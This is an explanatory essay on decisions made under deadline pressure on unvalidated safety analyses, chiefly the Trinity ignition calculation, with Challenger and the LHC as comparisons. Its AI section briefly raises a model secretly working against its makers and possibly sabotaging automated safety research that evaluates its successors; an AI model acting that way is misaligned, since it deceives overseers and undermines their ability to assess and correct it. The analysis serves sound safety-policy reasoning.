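# Historical decisions made on unvalidated safety analyses under deadline pressure: Trinity, the Large Hadron Collider and Challenger, and what they suggest for AI labs

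## What does it mean to decide on an unvalidated safety analysis?

Engineers and scientists regularly judge whether something is safe before anyone has tried it. Usually they can test a part of it or a smaller version, or look at how similar projects have gone. Sometimes they cannot, or have not, and somebody has to decide anyway. Three such decisions are well documented. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, was about to set off the first nuclear explosion, and its physicists had considered whether the heat might ignite the atmosphere. In January 1986 NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger in colder weather than at any earlier shuttle launch. In September 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which some critics thought might destroy the Earth.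 Companies that build AI systems now face decisions of a similar form.

The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, and the Large Hadron Collider has run without harming the planet. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off, and its seven crew died. When the risk of disaster is small, outcomes like these are a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. A decision with a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster ends well ninety-nine times in a hundred, so a good outcome is likely whether or not the people in charge reasoned carefully. We therefore need to examine their reasoning at the time separately, and a few terms make that easier.

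### The terms

A *safety analysis* is a calculation or argument meant to show that an action will not cause a particular harm. For example, an engineer calculates that a new footbridge will hold forty people, and the town relies on that calculation to open the bridge before anyone has tested it with forty people. The calculation only covers weight, so it doesn't rule out other harms, such as people slipping on the deck in the rain.

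*Validation* means testing whether an analysis is true of the world. The engineer could load the bridge with sandbags and measure the sag, or compare the figures with someone else's measurements of an identical bridge. The engineer could also rely on a long run of earlier bridges whose sag the same method had predicted correctly. But that record must be long enough to support the claim, and for claims about rare events it almost never is. The philosopher Huw Price notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. At that pace, 100,000 flights would take about 11,000 years, so flight history could never have confirmed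 the managers' figure, although it could have refuted it within a decade or so.

*Checking the working* means confirming that the steps of an analysis follow from its assumptions, without testing the assumptions, so it is a more modest job than validation. In a hospital, a second nurse who recalculates a dose before it is injected will catch a misplaced decimal point but probably not a wrong diagnosis. Such checks are well worth having. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on very small risks with very high stakes, puts the overall rate of dose errors in hospitals at about 1 to 2 per cent, and suggests that people who write risk assessments are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable at arithmetic. But three people can go through a calculation line by line without validating it. The phrase "we checked the numbers" can refer to either checking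 the working or validating the analysis, which causes a good deal of confusion.

*Independent review* is examination by people who did not write the analysis and do not answer to those who want the project to proceed. Someone buying a house, for example, hires their own surveyor instead of relying on the seller's. A second surveyor from a different firm would not be independent if the seller paid them, because they would still answer to someone who wants the sale. Even an independent reviewer has not validated an analysis if they only recheck its algebra. Independent reviewers may also be hard to find in subjects that few people understand. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about attempts to stop the collider through the courts, observed that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, whether in keeping a career in science or in not being killed by a black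 hole.

When analysts lack the measurements they would like, they often use a *bounding argument*, which assumes the worst at each uncertain point and shows that the harm still does not follow. Suppose eight people want to ride in a lift and nobody knows their weights. If all eight weighed 150 kilograms, the load would be 1,200 kilograms, so they could ride safely if the cable holds 2,000. The argument doesn't need the true weights, but it does require that someone has thought of every uncertain point, including anything heavy the passengers are carrying. It also gives only an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may be just under that limit or far below it. As Kent (2003) explained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a bound of this sort comes from failing to observe something that one would expect to observe if the risk were larger.

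The *burden of proof* is the rule, stated or not, on whether someone must show safety before going ahead or show danger before stopping. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt, and if doubt remains the defendant goes free. Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, contrasts the courts with the emergency room, where staff treat a possible heart attack as a real one and accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. The choice of rule makes little difference when the evidence is strong either way, but it decides the matter when the evidence is thin, as it often is with an unvalidated analysis. Price argues that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously.

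*Power to delay* is the formal or practical ability of a person or body to postpone the decision. An airline captain who refuses to take off in fog has formal power to delay. A mechanic who has not finished fitting a part has practical power, even without formal authority, because the aircraft cannot leave until the work is done. An employee may have the formal right to halt work but little practical power to do so, because they know that employees who use that right are punished.

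*Deadline pressure* exists when the people who judge whether the analysis is good enough lose something by waiting. The builder of the footbridge would be under deadline pressure if they paid a penalty for each day the opening slipped and also decided when the concrete had hardened. If an inspector on a fixed salary decided instead, the deadline would still exist but would influence the decision much less.

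### Why the test may have to come after the decision

Validating a safety analysis before the decision may be impossible for at least three reasons.

There may be no small-scale test that can validate a safety analysis. Whether a fire spreads depends partly on its size, so an ember going out on damp grass is poor evidence about what a burning barn would do to the same field. The worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere was somewhat similar. On 7 May 1945, staff at the test site in New Mexico held a rehearsal with a large amount of conventional explosives. It let them try out their instruments, but it could not show what a nuclear explosion does to the air around it. OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a history from the US Department of Energy, points out that nobody had ever seen a nuclear explosion.

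The harm may be irreversible. Cockpit checklists and hospital triage rules are good largely because people wrote them after things had gone wrong, and Price remarks that novel risks do not allow this trial and error. If the feared event is the end of the world, there can be no past failures from which to estimate a rate, and no second attempt with a better analysis. There is also no agreed figure for how unlikely such an event must be before one may go ahead. Kent wrote in 2003 that this question seemed never to have been seriously examined, and that the scientists a laboratory happened to consult were in effect answering it by their personal standards.

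Or the only full test may be the act itself. When CERN (2008) announced the starting date of the collider, it described the machine as "in a sense, its own prototype". The staff still cooled the eight sectors of the ring to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, tested 1,600 superconducting magnets, and powered up each sector before running all eight together. This work validated the engineering, but it had no bearing on what collisions might produce at energies that no earlier accelerator had reached. The direct test of that was to make the collisions. Physicists could look for indirect evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at such energies for billions of years. Raising the energy in stages gives some protection if a harm grows gradually, but much less if it appears abruptly above some threshold.

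The bomb test likewise validated calculations only once they were no longer needed. The explosion released energy equal to 21,000 tons of TNT, about four times what most people at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had predicted. The risk of igniting the air was covered by a separate calculation with its own margin, but the error in the predicted yield shows how far off experts can be the first time something is tried.

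None of these obstacles quite applies to Challenger. The disputed part was a rubber ring, which can be tested in a cold chamber. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the rocket boosters, told the Presidential Commission that he and a colleague had been trying since the previous October to get data on how well the rings sprang back. So an analysis can be unvalidated because nobody could test it or because nobody had yet done so, and a decision-maker who hears only "we have no data" cannot tell which.

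### The three cases

The Manhattan Project planned the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, for the early morning of 16 July 1945 on a remote corner of a bombing range 210 miles south of Los Alamos. The bomb used a new method, implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. The scientists wanted to know whether the method worked because several more plutonium bombs were being prepared for use against Japan. Their largest practical concern was radioactivity, and the Army stood ready to evacuate the surrounding area. The larger fear, which the project's physicists had examined on paper, was that the explosion might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. While the group waited for the rain to stop, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the air and, if it did, whether it would destroy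 only New Mexico or the whole world. Going ahead with the test meant pursuing a weapon for the war at the risk of killing everyone if the calculation was wrong.

Challenger's mission 51-L was due to lift off from Florida at 9.38 on the morning of 28 January 1986, with seven people aboard and no means of escape. Managers had called off an attempt the day before because of crosswinds. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, so that hot gas could escape past them. The company calculated that the seals had been at 53 degrees (12 °C) on the coldest earlier launch. NASA classed the seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that their failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. NASA also had reasons not to wait. It had scheduled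 fifteen flights for 1986 after managing nine the year before, and it had promised customers that their satellites would go up on time.

The LHC is a ring 27 kilometres round, on average 100 metres beneath Switzerland and France. It was designed to collide protons at a combined energy of 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), seven times what its nearest rival, the Tevatron near Chicago, could reach. Each collision would release only about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding, but in an extremely small space. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report commissioned by CERN's management, examined the dangers that physicists had discussed in print. The public worried mostly about microscopic black holes that might linger and grow. Another possible danger was the strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of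 itself. CERN set 10 September 2008 for the first beam, with television coverage. The beam was to circulate that day at only 0.45 TeV, well below what the Tevatron already achieved, and anything new would come later, with collisions at higher energy. The possible loss of the planet had to be weighed against a project that CERN had begun building after a decision in 1991 and, in Johnson's account, nearly 9,000 physicists taking part in the laboratory's experiments.

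The same questions apply to each of these decisions:

1. What did the analysts claim, and about which harm?
2. What did the claim rest on: measurements, established theory, or assumptions about quantities nobody had measured?
3. Who examined it, how independent were they, and did they validate it or check the working?
4. What set the date, and who would have paid for missing it?
5. Who could have delayed, on paper and in practice, and would they have had to prove danger to do so?
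6. What did people learn afterwards about whether the analysis was right?

AI laboratories raise these questions because AI systems can now produce safety research faster than people can test it. *Automated safety research* is research on making AI systems safe that AI systems largely do themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on the open problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and that do better at it than human researchers. They think the supply of human researchers limits progress in the field. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most advanced models already help develop their successors. But much of this work aims at scores on tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study in which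 agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, describes these as "only proxies" for how a model misbehaves in real use. Before a release, a laboratory would like to know how likely it is that the new model is secretly working against its makers, and nobody can measure that directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could persuade researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no AI agent were trying to sabotage the work, since errors in automated research are probably harder to find than errors in human research. The model under assessment may also go on to do the research for the next assessment, which had no counterpart in 1945, 1986 or 2008, so the laboratory must also judge whether people will be able to evaluate that research.

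## How did Los Alamos conclude that the bomb would not ignite the air?

The fullest account of the argument is a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. The report is short, and a reader can follow most of it with school arithmetic. Teller had raised the worry himself at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, according to the nuclear physicists Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Less is known about the calculations that physicists made before the test, but they were probably similar to those in the 1946 report.

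### Why nitrogen, and when a fire spreads

A nuclear reaction releases energy when it rearranges protons and neutrons into more tightly bound nuclei. Oxygen and argon nuclei are already tightly bound, so they can release little energy. Nitrogen-14, which makes up most of the air, is less tightly bound. If two nitrogen-14 nuclei fused, they could form a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This would release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times more than the few electronvolts per molecule released by an ordinary chemical reaction.

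The two nitrogen nuclei would release more energy if they merged completely into silicon and emitted the surplus as a gamma ray. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set this outcome aside because such reactions are rare and the gamma ray would leave the hot region without heating it.

Nitrogen nuclei in ordinary air never fuse, because they are positively charged and repel each other. To touch, they must approach with about 8.5 MeV of energy, a threshold called the Coulomb barrier. Extreme heat, such as that of a bomb, could supply this energy.

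Fusing a few nuclei would not be enough to cause a catastrophe, however. A damp log goes out when you take it from a flame because it loses heat faster than its own burning supplies it. In the same way, burning could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost. So the three men looked for an ignition temperature, the point at which gains would catch up with losses. If there was no such temperature, the air could not keep burning however hot a bomb made it.

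### How fast could the air gain energy?

The Los Alamos physicists did not know several of the quantities they needed. Their stated policy was "exaggerating the dangers" wherever something looked questionable, so their report is a bounding argument in the sense introduced earlier.

The most serious unknown was the chance that two nitrogen nuclei react when they meet. Physicists express this chance as a *cross section*, the area of an imaginary target that one nucleus presents to another, in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In 1946 nobody had measured the cross section for this reaction, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the physical size of the nuclei. Two nitrogen nuclei touch when their centres are about 8 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres apart, and a circle with that radius has an area of about 2 barns. Using the whole area assumes that every pair of nuclei that touches will fuse,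 although in reality many would bounce apart.

They made two more pessimistic choices. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. In the first part of the argument, they also assumed that all of this energy stayed where the reaction happened, although fast particles would carry some of it away.

With those choices the gain is easy to work out. For each nitrogen nucleus it is

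gain = ½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *σ* the cross section, *v* the average speed at which nuclei approach each other and *Q* the energy per reaction. The half is there because two nuclei share each reaction.

Physicists often quote very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, more than seven thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Nuclei at that temperature approach each other at about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, and a cubic centimetre of air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them. Multiplying *n*, *σ* and *v* gives about 150,000 reactions per second for each nucleus, so an average nucleus would last about seven microseconds before fusing. The energy gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second per nucleus.

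This version ignores the repulsion between the nuclei, so the three men also ran the calculation a second way. They kept the full 2 barns for collisions above the 8.5 MeV barrier and cut it sharply for collisions below. Nuclei can still fuse below the barrier by *tunnelling*, a quantum effect that occasionally lets a particle pass a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. George Gamow had derived a formula for the chance of this, which falls extremely fast as the energy drops. At a temperature of 10 MeV, most of the collisions that count have enough energy to clear the barrier, so the second calculation changes the gain only modestly, but at lower temperatures the effect is enormous. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around a real explosion at a few million degrees, where the nuclei that fuse would collide with energies of a few tenths of an MeV. At 0.3 MeV, Gamow's formula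 gives a chance of tunnelling below one in 10⁷⁰.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also examined other reactions that might help the main one along. Protons worried them a little, because an explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen. But they estimated that the cross section for protons striking nitrogen was at most about 1 barn, less than the 2 barns they had assumed for nitrogen striking nitrogen. The first reactions would also release neutrons and alpha particles, which would strike more nitrogen. The highest cross section measured for those collisions was only about an eighth of a barn.

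### How fast would it lose energy?

At these temperatures, nitrogen atoms lose all seven of their electrons. When one of these free electrons swerves past a nucleus, it slows and gives off an X-ray. Physicists call this *bremsstrahlung*, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and carry energy away.

According to the report, X-rays would take energy from the matter even if the fireball were large enough to trap them. The trapped radiation would have to fill the whole region until it was as hot as the matter, which would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the nitrogen could release.

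The rate of energy loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which would be much cooler than the nuclei. Nuclei trade energy easily with other nuclei of similar mass, but poorly with electrons, which are thousands of times lighter, much as a bowling ball barely slows when it hits a ping-pong ball. The three men therefore gave the nuclei and the electrons separate temperatures. For each nuclear temperature, they found the electron temperature at which the electrons radiated as much energy as they received from the nuclei. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at roughly half an MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less, so using separate temperatures made ignition look more likely, but it was also more realistic than using a single shared temperature.

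### The safety factor

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy losses to gains the "safety factor". When it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it. Their graph has one curve for the radiation loss and two for the gain, with and without Gamow's correction. The loss curve lies above both gain curves throughout.

The safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, depends on the temperature. In the Gamow version, losses at low temperatures are thousands of times greater than gains. As the air gets hotter, more collisions get past the barrier between nuclei and the gap narrows. The abstract's "only disquieting feature" is this fall in the safety factor, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The gain there is 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus, which implies a loss of about 2.1 million.

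The body of the report also appears to put the margin at about 2.5. The two figures may rest on different assumptions about tunnelling, since the Gamow version has smaller gains and hence a larger margin. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes from the report's summary and is close to the ratio given by the standard bremsstrahlung formula with a cross-section of 2 barns at every energy.

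A margin of 1.6 means that, with every other assumption unchanged, the reaction would sustain itself if the true cross section were above about 3.2 barns instead of the guessed 2. The guess was close to a true maximum, because nitrogen nuclei that collide with 10 MeV have a wavelength far smaller than they are, so they act almost like solid balls that must touch to react. Slow neutrons, by contrast, have a wavelength much larger than a nucleus and can react with certain nuclei as if those nuclei were thousands of times larger than they are. For the nitrogen nuclei, quantum effects might raise the cross section from 2 barns to perhaps 2.3, though the estimate of the nuclear radius could also be somewhat off. Wiescher and Langanke report that when physicists later measured the reaction, its probability was smaller than the guess.

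### How large a bomb would it take?

The second line of argument concerns whether a bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV in the first place.

The hot region must be large enough to keep its own energy. In the magnesium reaction, the alpha particle carries about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released because it is much the lighter of the two products. If it leaves the hot region before slowing down, the region loses that energy. The three men took the distance it needs to slow down in such hot air to be about 57 metres, so they considered a sphere with that radius.

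Such a sphere holds about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus has 15 MeV of kinetic energy, for a total of 4.5 × 10³² MeV. The electrons add roughly half that, bringing the total close to 7 × 10³² MeV. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 4.5 × 10²⁶ MeV, equivalent to 17,000 tons of TNT. Heating the sphere would therefore require splitting every atom in about 1.5 million kilograms, with all the energy going into the sphere.

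A fission bomb gives off most of its energy as radiation, and the three men estimated that at most 1 per cent might heat the air in the required way. That raises the requirement to about 150 million kilograms.

The Trinity bomb's plutonium core weighed about 6 kilograms, and the explosion released as much energy as the complete splitting of about 1.2 kilograms. That was about a million times too little to ignite the air if all the energy had gone into it, and about a hundred million times too little if 1 per cent had.

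They also considered a reaction that needs a smaller sphere, in which two nitrogen nuclei rearrange into carbon and oxygen. These heavier fragments carry more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of about 7 metres would hold the energy. By the same arithmetic, this would require the complete fission of about 2,800 kilograms of material, or 280 tonnes at 1 per cent efficiency, which is still far more than was available in 1945. The reaction also releases only about 10.5 MeV, so the safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7.

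The two arguments complement each other. The margin in the energy balance is small only at temperatures to which no 1945 bomb could heat enough air, and at the temperatures such a bomb could reach, the nuclei almost never fuse. Trinity would therefore have been dangerous only if the tunnelling formula had been wrong by dozens of powers of ten, and an error in the cross section at 10 MeV would not have mattered.

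The argument also had to cover the bombs that Teller wanted to build next, which he was already promoting and which would be fuelled by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to the report, such a weapon might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy would go into radiation. Wiescher and Langanke read the abstract as leaving a potential danger from these larger weapons, but the abstract also says that even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube ten metres on a side, would not make a chain reaction in air possible. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes that sentence.

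The reason is a further energy loss, which grows with the size of the fireball. In a large fireball, X-rays are likely to hit electrons on their way out, and fast electrons on average pass energy to them, so the X-rays leave with more energy than they had at the start. This is the reverse of ordinary Compton scattering, in which the X-ray loses energy to the electron. By the three men's estimate, this loss would extinguish a spreading wave of burning air within a distance that is small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. So if a bomb were big enough that the second argument no longer applied, the first would be stronger.

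### What rested on measurement and what on assumption?

Much of the analysis was well supported. Physicists could calculate the energy of each reaction from the measured masses of the nuclei, and they knew the density of air and the energy of fission. They had measured how neutrons and alpha particles react with nitrogen, at least over part of the range. The electrical repulsion between nuclei was very well understood. Gamow's tunnelling formula had explained alpha decay, and Gamow and Teller had used it in 1938 to calculate how fast nuclei fuse in stars. Nobody had observed how a gas at 100 billion degrees cools, but the theory of how a single electron radiates was well established.

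Los Alamos assumed a value for the nitrogen-nitrogen cross section, but this was a safe kind of assumption because there was a natural worst case to adopt.

Other assumptions had no worst case. The calculation considers certain reactions and a simple, flat front of burning air. If someone had overlooked a reaction, or if air could burn in some more complicated pattern, exaggerating the known quantities would not have helped. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller said so themselves. They allowed a "distant probability" that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. (Kent quotes the phrase this way, while other writers have "distant possibility".)

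Their second caveat concerns a fire that starts and then goes out. They wrote that even if the burning stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide. If all the nitrogen within 300 metres fused and released 17.7 MeV per reaction, the explosion would equal about 1.5 million megatons of TNT, some seventy million times Trinity. Proving that a fire must eventually die out would therefore not have been enough to rule out a disaster.

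The report also covers only runaway heating. Wiescher and Langanke point out that it omits a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot ignite the air, but nuclear tests produced enough carbon-14 this way to double its proportion in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

The closing paragraph is more guarded than the abstract. It says it is "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, and that an unlimited spread is even less likely. It then says that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" make further work "highly desirable". The three writers believed their conclusion, and several nuclear explosions had already failed to ignite the air, but they still wanted somebody to measure the cross section.

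The report does not estimate how likely the bomb was to ignite the air. Kent finds its arguments convincing and grounded in well-established physics, but finds no basis in it for deriving a probability. The safety factor is a ratio between two rates of energy flow, so a factor of 1.6 does not correspond to any particular odds. To calculate the odds, one would need to know how likely it was that the cross section exceeded 3.2 barns at temperatures a bomb could reach, and how likely it was that air could burn in a way nobody had thought of. A few years of experiments might have produced an estimate of the first probability, but it is hard to see what experiment could have produced one for the second.

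## How was the ignition calculation checked, and who could have delayed the Trinity test?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked for further experiments in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Those who went ahead with the test had relied on earlier calculations and on the word of a few theorists. Documents cover part of how that happened. The rest comes from recollections, several of them decades old, which conflict in places.

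### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

In June 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, took charge of the work on bomb design, and that summer he called a few theorists together to plan it. *Manhattan District History*, the official record of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), places the conference in late June and lists nine participants, though other accounts put it in July. The group spent much of its time on Teller's proposal to use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium. Teller realized that a bomb that could do this might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

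Hans Bethe, who took part, later led the theorists at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he remembered the "great excitement" that followed. Oppenheimer went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, and they talked in private at a lake in Michigan where Compton was on holiday. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, dates the meeting to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer travelled from Los Alamos. Wiescher and Langanke say he left from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's memory better.

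Accounts also differ on what the two men decided. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that they wanted more experiments to confirm that the air would not burn. In Ball's version, they felt they had to press on in case Germany built a bomb first, and would try to quantify the risk in the meantime. They may well have decided both. But if the project needed experimental confirmation before it exploded anything, the burden of proof lay with those who thought the test was safe, and nobody measured the nitrogen reaction before the test.

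In an interview for the Web of Stories archive, Teller said that Compton counted the ignition question among the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory. Hawkins and colleagues give a more ordinary reason, that the research was scattered over nine universities and institutes and the lack of a single site was delaying it.

Bethe had meanwhile examined whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and react, and he found it "just incredibly unlikely". As John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tells it, Bethe went away and came back an hour later to say "rubbish". In a 1982 interview that Ball quotes, Bethe said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan.

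Bethe was a good person to ask because he had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun in 1939. Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, recalled that Oppenheimer's Berkeley group had been pursuing the carbon cycle, a chain of reactions that powers stars, but missed it because experimenters gave them a wrong result for nitrogen. Bethe did not have that result, so he had to guess how the nitrogen reaction went, and he guessed correctly. That single guess gave his colleagues some evidence, though not much, that they could trust his judgement about nitrogen.

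At the temperatures a fission bomb could reach, the repulsion between nuclei was almost enough by itself to rule out ignition. This weakens Wiescher and Langanke's objection that nobody could call ignition impossible without measured cross sections. A more serious problem is that Compton, who had more authority than anyone else discussed so far, apparently saw neither Bethe's calculations nor the better ones that followed. Bethe said so in 1991, adding that Compton kept worrying until after the war.

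### The wartime calculation

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, who had also been at the Berkeley conference. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and a colleague whose name is inaudible on the recording. Later writers cite a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, numbered LA-001, but historians know it only from such references. The number is suspicious because Serber identifies the notes from his April 1943 introductory lectures for new staff as report LA-1, the first technical document the laboratory issued.

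The surviving write-up is therefore the 1946 report, which came after the test, although some retellings treat it as the analysis on which the test relied. Some accounts date it to 14 August 1946 and others to the autumn. Ball says that the government declassified it in 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke say 1979.

Hawkins, a philosopher who wrote the wartime volume of the official history, gives the best indication of what the earlier calculation contained. The physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react in the most energetic way open to them, with the largest cross sections theory allowed. They found that at a temperature of 3 MeV the air would lose energy 60 times faster than it gained it. That temperature was about a hundred times higher than the one at which they expected deuterium to start burning, and even further above any temperature in a fission bomb. The 1946 report's margin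 of 1.6 applies at a much higher temperature, so the two figures need not conflict. But Hawkins dated his preface August 1946, so he may also have drawn on the later work.

Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition out. He also argued that matter in the observable universe is generally stable, but admitted that exploding stars were a possible exception. He wrote that most people believed gravity powered those explosions, although there was almost no real knowledge on the subject. Astronomers now think that one common type of supernova is a runaway nuclear explosion in a very dense dead star, so his supporting argument rested on a belief that was partly wrong. This does not undermine the calculation, because conditions in such a star are very different from those in air.

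### "The arithmetic, not the physics"

Shortly before the test, somebody at Los Alamos wanted a further check. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who joined the laboratory in April 1945, ran its IBM calculating machines, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Hamming*. In a recollection published in 1998, he said a man had asked him to check some arithmetic. Hamming meant to pass the job to a subordinate until the man told him the result was the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere.

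Hamming did the work himself. The next day he told the man that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he could not vouch for the cross-section formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, because no experiment could have reached the necessary energies. The man replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics, and left. A friend saw Hamming pacing the corridor and asked what was wrong. Hamming explained, and the friend told him not to worry, because "no one will ever blame you".

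Both men knew that this checked only the working, but it was still worth doing. Serber remembered that Oppenheimer's pre-war papers got the essentials right, sometimes before anyone else, but might be wrong by a factor of π. An error of that size would eliminate a safety factor of 1.6. Hamming was also right to raise his objection. Assuming the worst-case cross section would have answered it, but by his account nobody explained that to him.

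Hamming's account has its own weaknesses. He published it more than fifty years after the event, and he remembered a probability, whereas the surviving calculations contain a ratio of energy loss to energy gain. He may have simplified the story or checked a calculation that has since been lost.

Everyone known to have examined the ignition question before the test worked for the project. Secrecy made independent review nearly impossible, although it did not prevent argument among the project's own scientists. Oppenheimer had persuaded the Army to let those at Los Alamos talk freely to one another. Serber's account of Gregory Breit, who led the bomb-design work before Oppenheimer, suggests why that mattered. Breit was extremely secretive, and Serber had heard that his estimates of the bomb's size and power were wrong by orders of magnitude.

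Teller raised the alarm, then supervised the work that dismissed it while also promoting a fusion bomb. His interest in the bomb could have biased him in either direction. It might have inclined him towards reassurance, but someone who hopes that fusion will be easy is also inclined to overestimate how readily nuclei react, which would make the air look more dangerous. In 1942 the group did overestimate how readily deuterium would react. Bethe recalled that they thought it might be very easy to ignite, and later found that it was very difficult.

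### What set the date?

The factories making uranium and plutonium set the general timetable. Hawkins and colleagues explain that Los Alamos had about two years before enough material would arrive for a bomb, and that after that it had to count every month's delay as a loss to the war. A test would use up material that the Army could have put into a weapon, so there could be one test or perhaps two. The laboratory first aimed for 4 July 1945 but abandoned that date because the moulds for the explosive charges were late.

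General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who commanded the Manhattan Project, ordered the test for 16 July so that President Truman would know whether he had an atomic bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam, near Berlin, over post-war Europe and the war with Japan. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history of the test by a Los Alamos historian, treats this deadline as the decisive constraint. Norris Bradbury, who supervised the bomb's assembly, had drawn up a schedule by 9 July with a single entry for the 16th: "BANG!", at four in the morning. That hour was chosen for secrecy, since most people nearby would be asleep.

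The Potsdam deadline had little effect on the ignition analysis. Bethe had reached his conclusion three years earlier, and Konopinski had elaborated it under little time pressure by wartime standards. The deadline did affect the judgements people were still making in July about the weather, the fallout and the bomb's explosive charges.

Compton reportedly said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, but someone less strict would have weighed that risk against the fear of a German bomb. That reason for taking the risk existed in 1942 but had gone by July 1945, because Germany surrendered about nine hours before the rehearsal explosion of 7 May. Carr describes nobody who reopened the ignition question as a result. There was no need to if the risk was truly zero, but for anyone who believed that some small risk remained, the case for running it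 was now weaker.

### Who could have postponed the test?

Groves had ordered the date, and he and Oppenheimer were the most senior people at the site. Kenneth Bainbridge, a Harvard physicist, was test director and held the keys to the master switches. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, forecast the weather. In the last 45 seconds, a young chemist named Donald Hornig had his hand on a knife switch that could have stopped the firing, ready to use it if ordered. Carr describes no formal rule for who could veto the test, so we have to judge from what these people did.

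Rain arrived on the night of 15 July. If the bomb had gone off at four in the morning as planned, the storm would have washed radioactive debris out of the cloud and onto the surrounding land. Postponing the test to another day would have left Truman without a result. Groves and Oppenheimer chose to wait a few hours for the storm to pass, accepting that more local people would be awake to see the flash. At about 4.45 Hubbard told Bainbridge that conditions at 5.30 would be "possible but not ideal". The senior men agreed to fire on that basis, and the bomb exploded at about 5.30.

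A safety concern did delay Trinity by an hour and a half. This was possible because everyone could see the danger, and because a short delay sacrificed some secrecy but did not mean missing the conference. Hubbard's influence came from his forecast, and he had no evident power to insist on a different day. Groves had brought in a second forecaster a few days earlier, and was still complaining about Hubbard's predictions in 1970.

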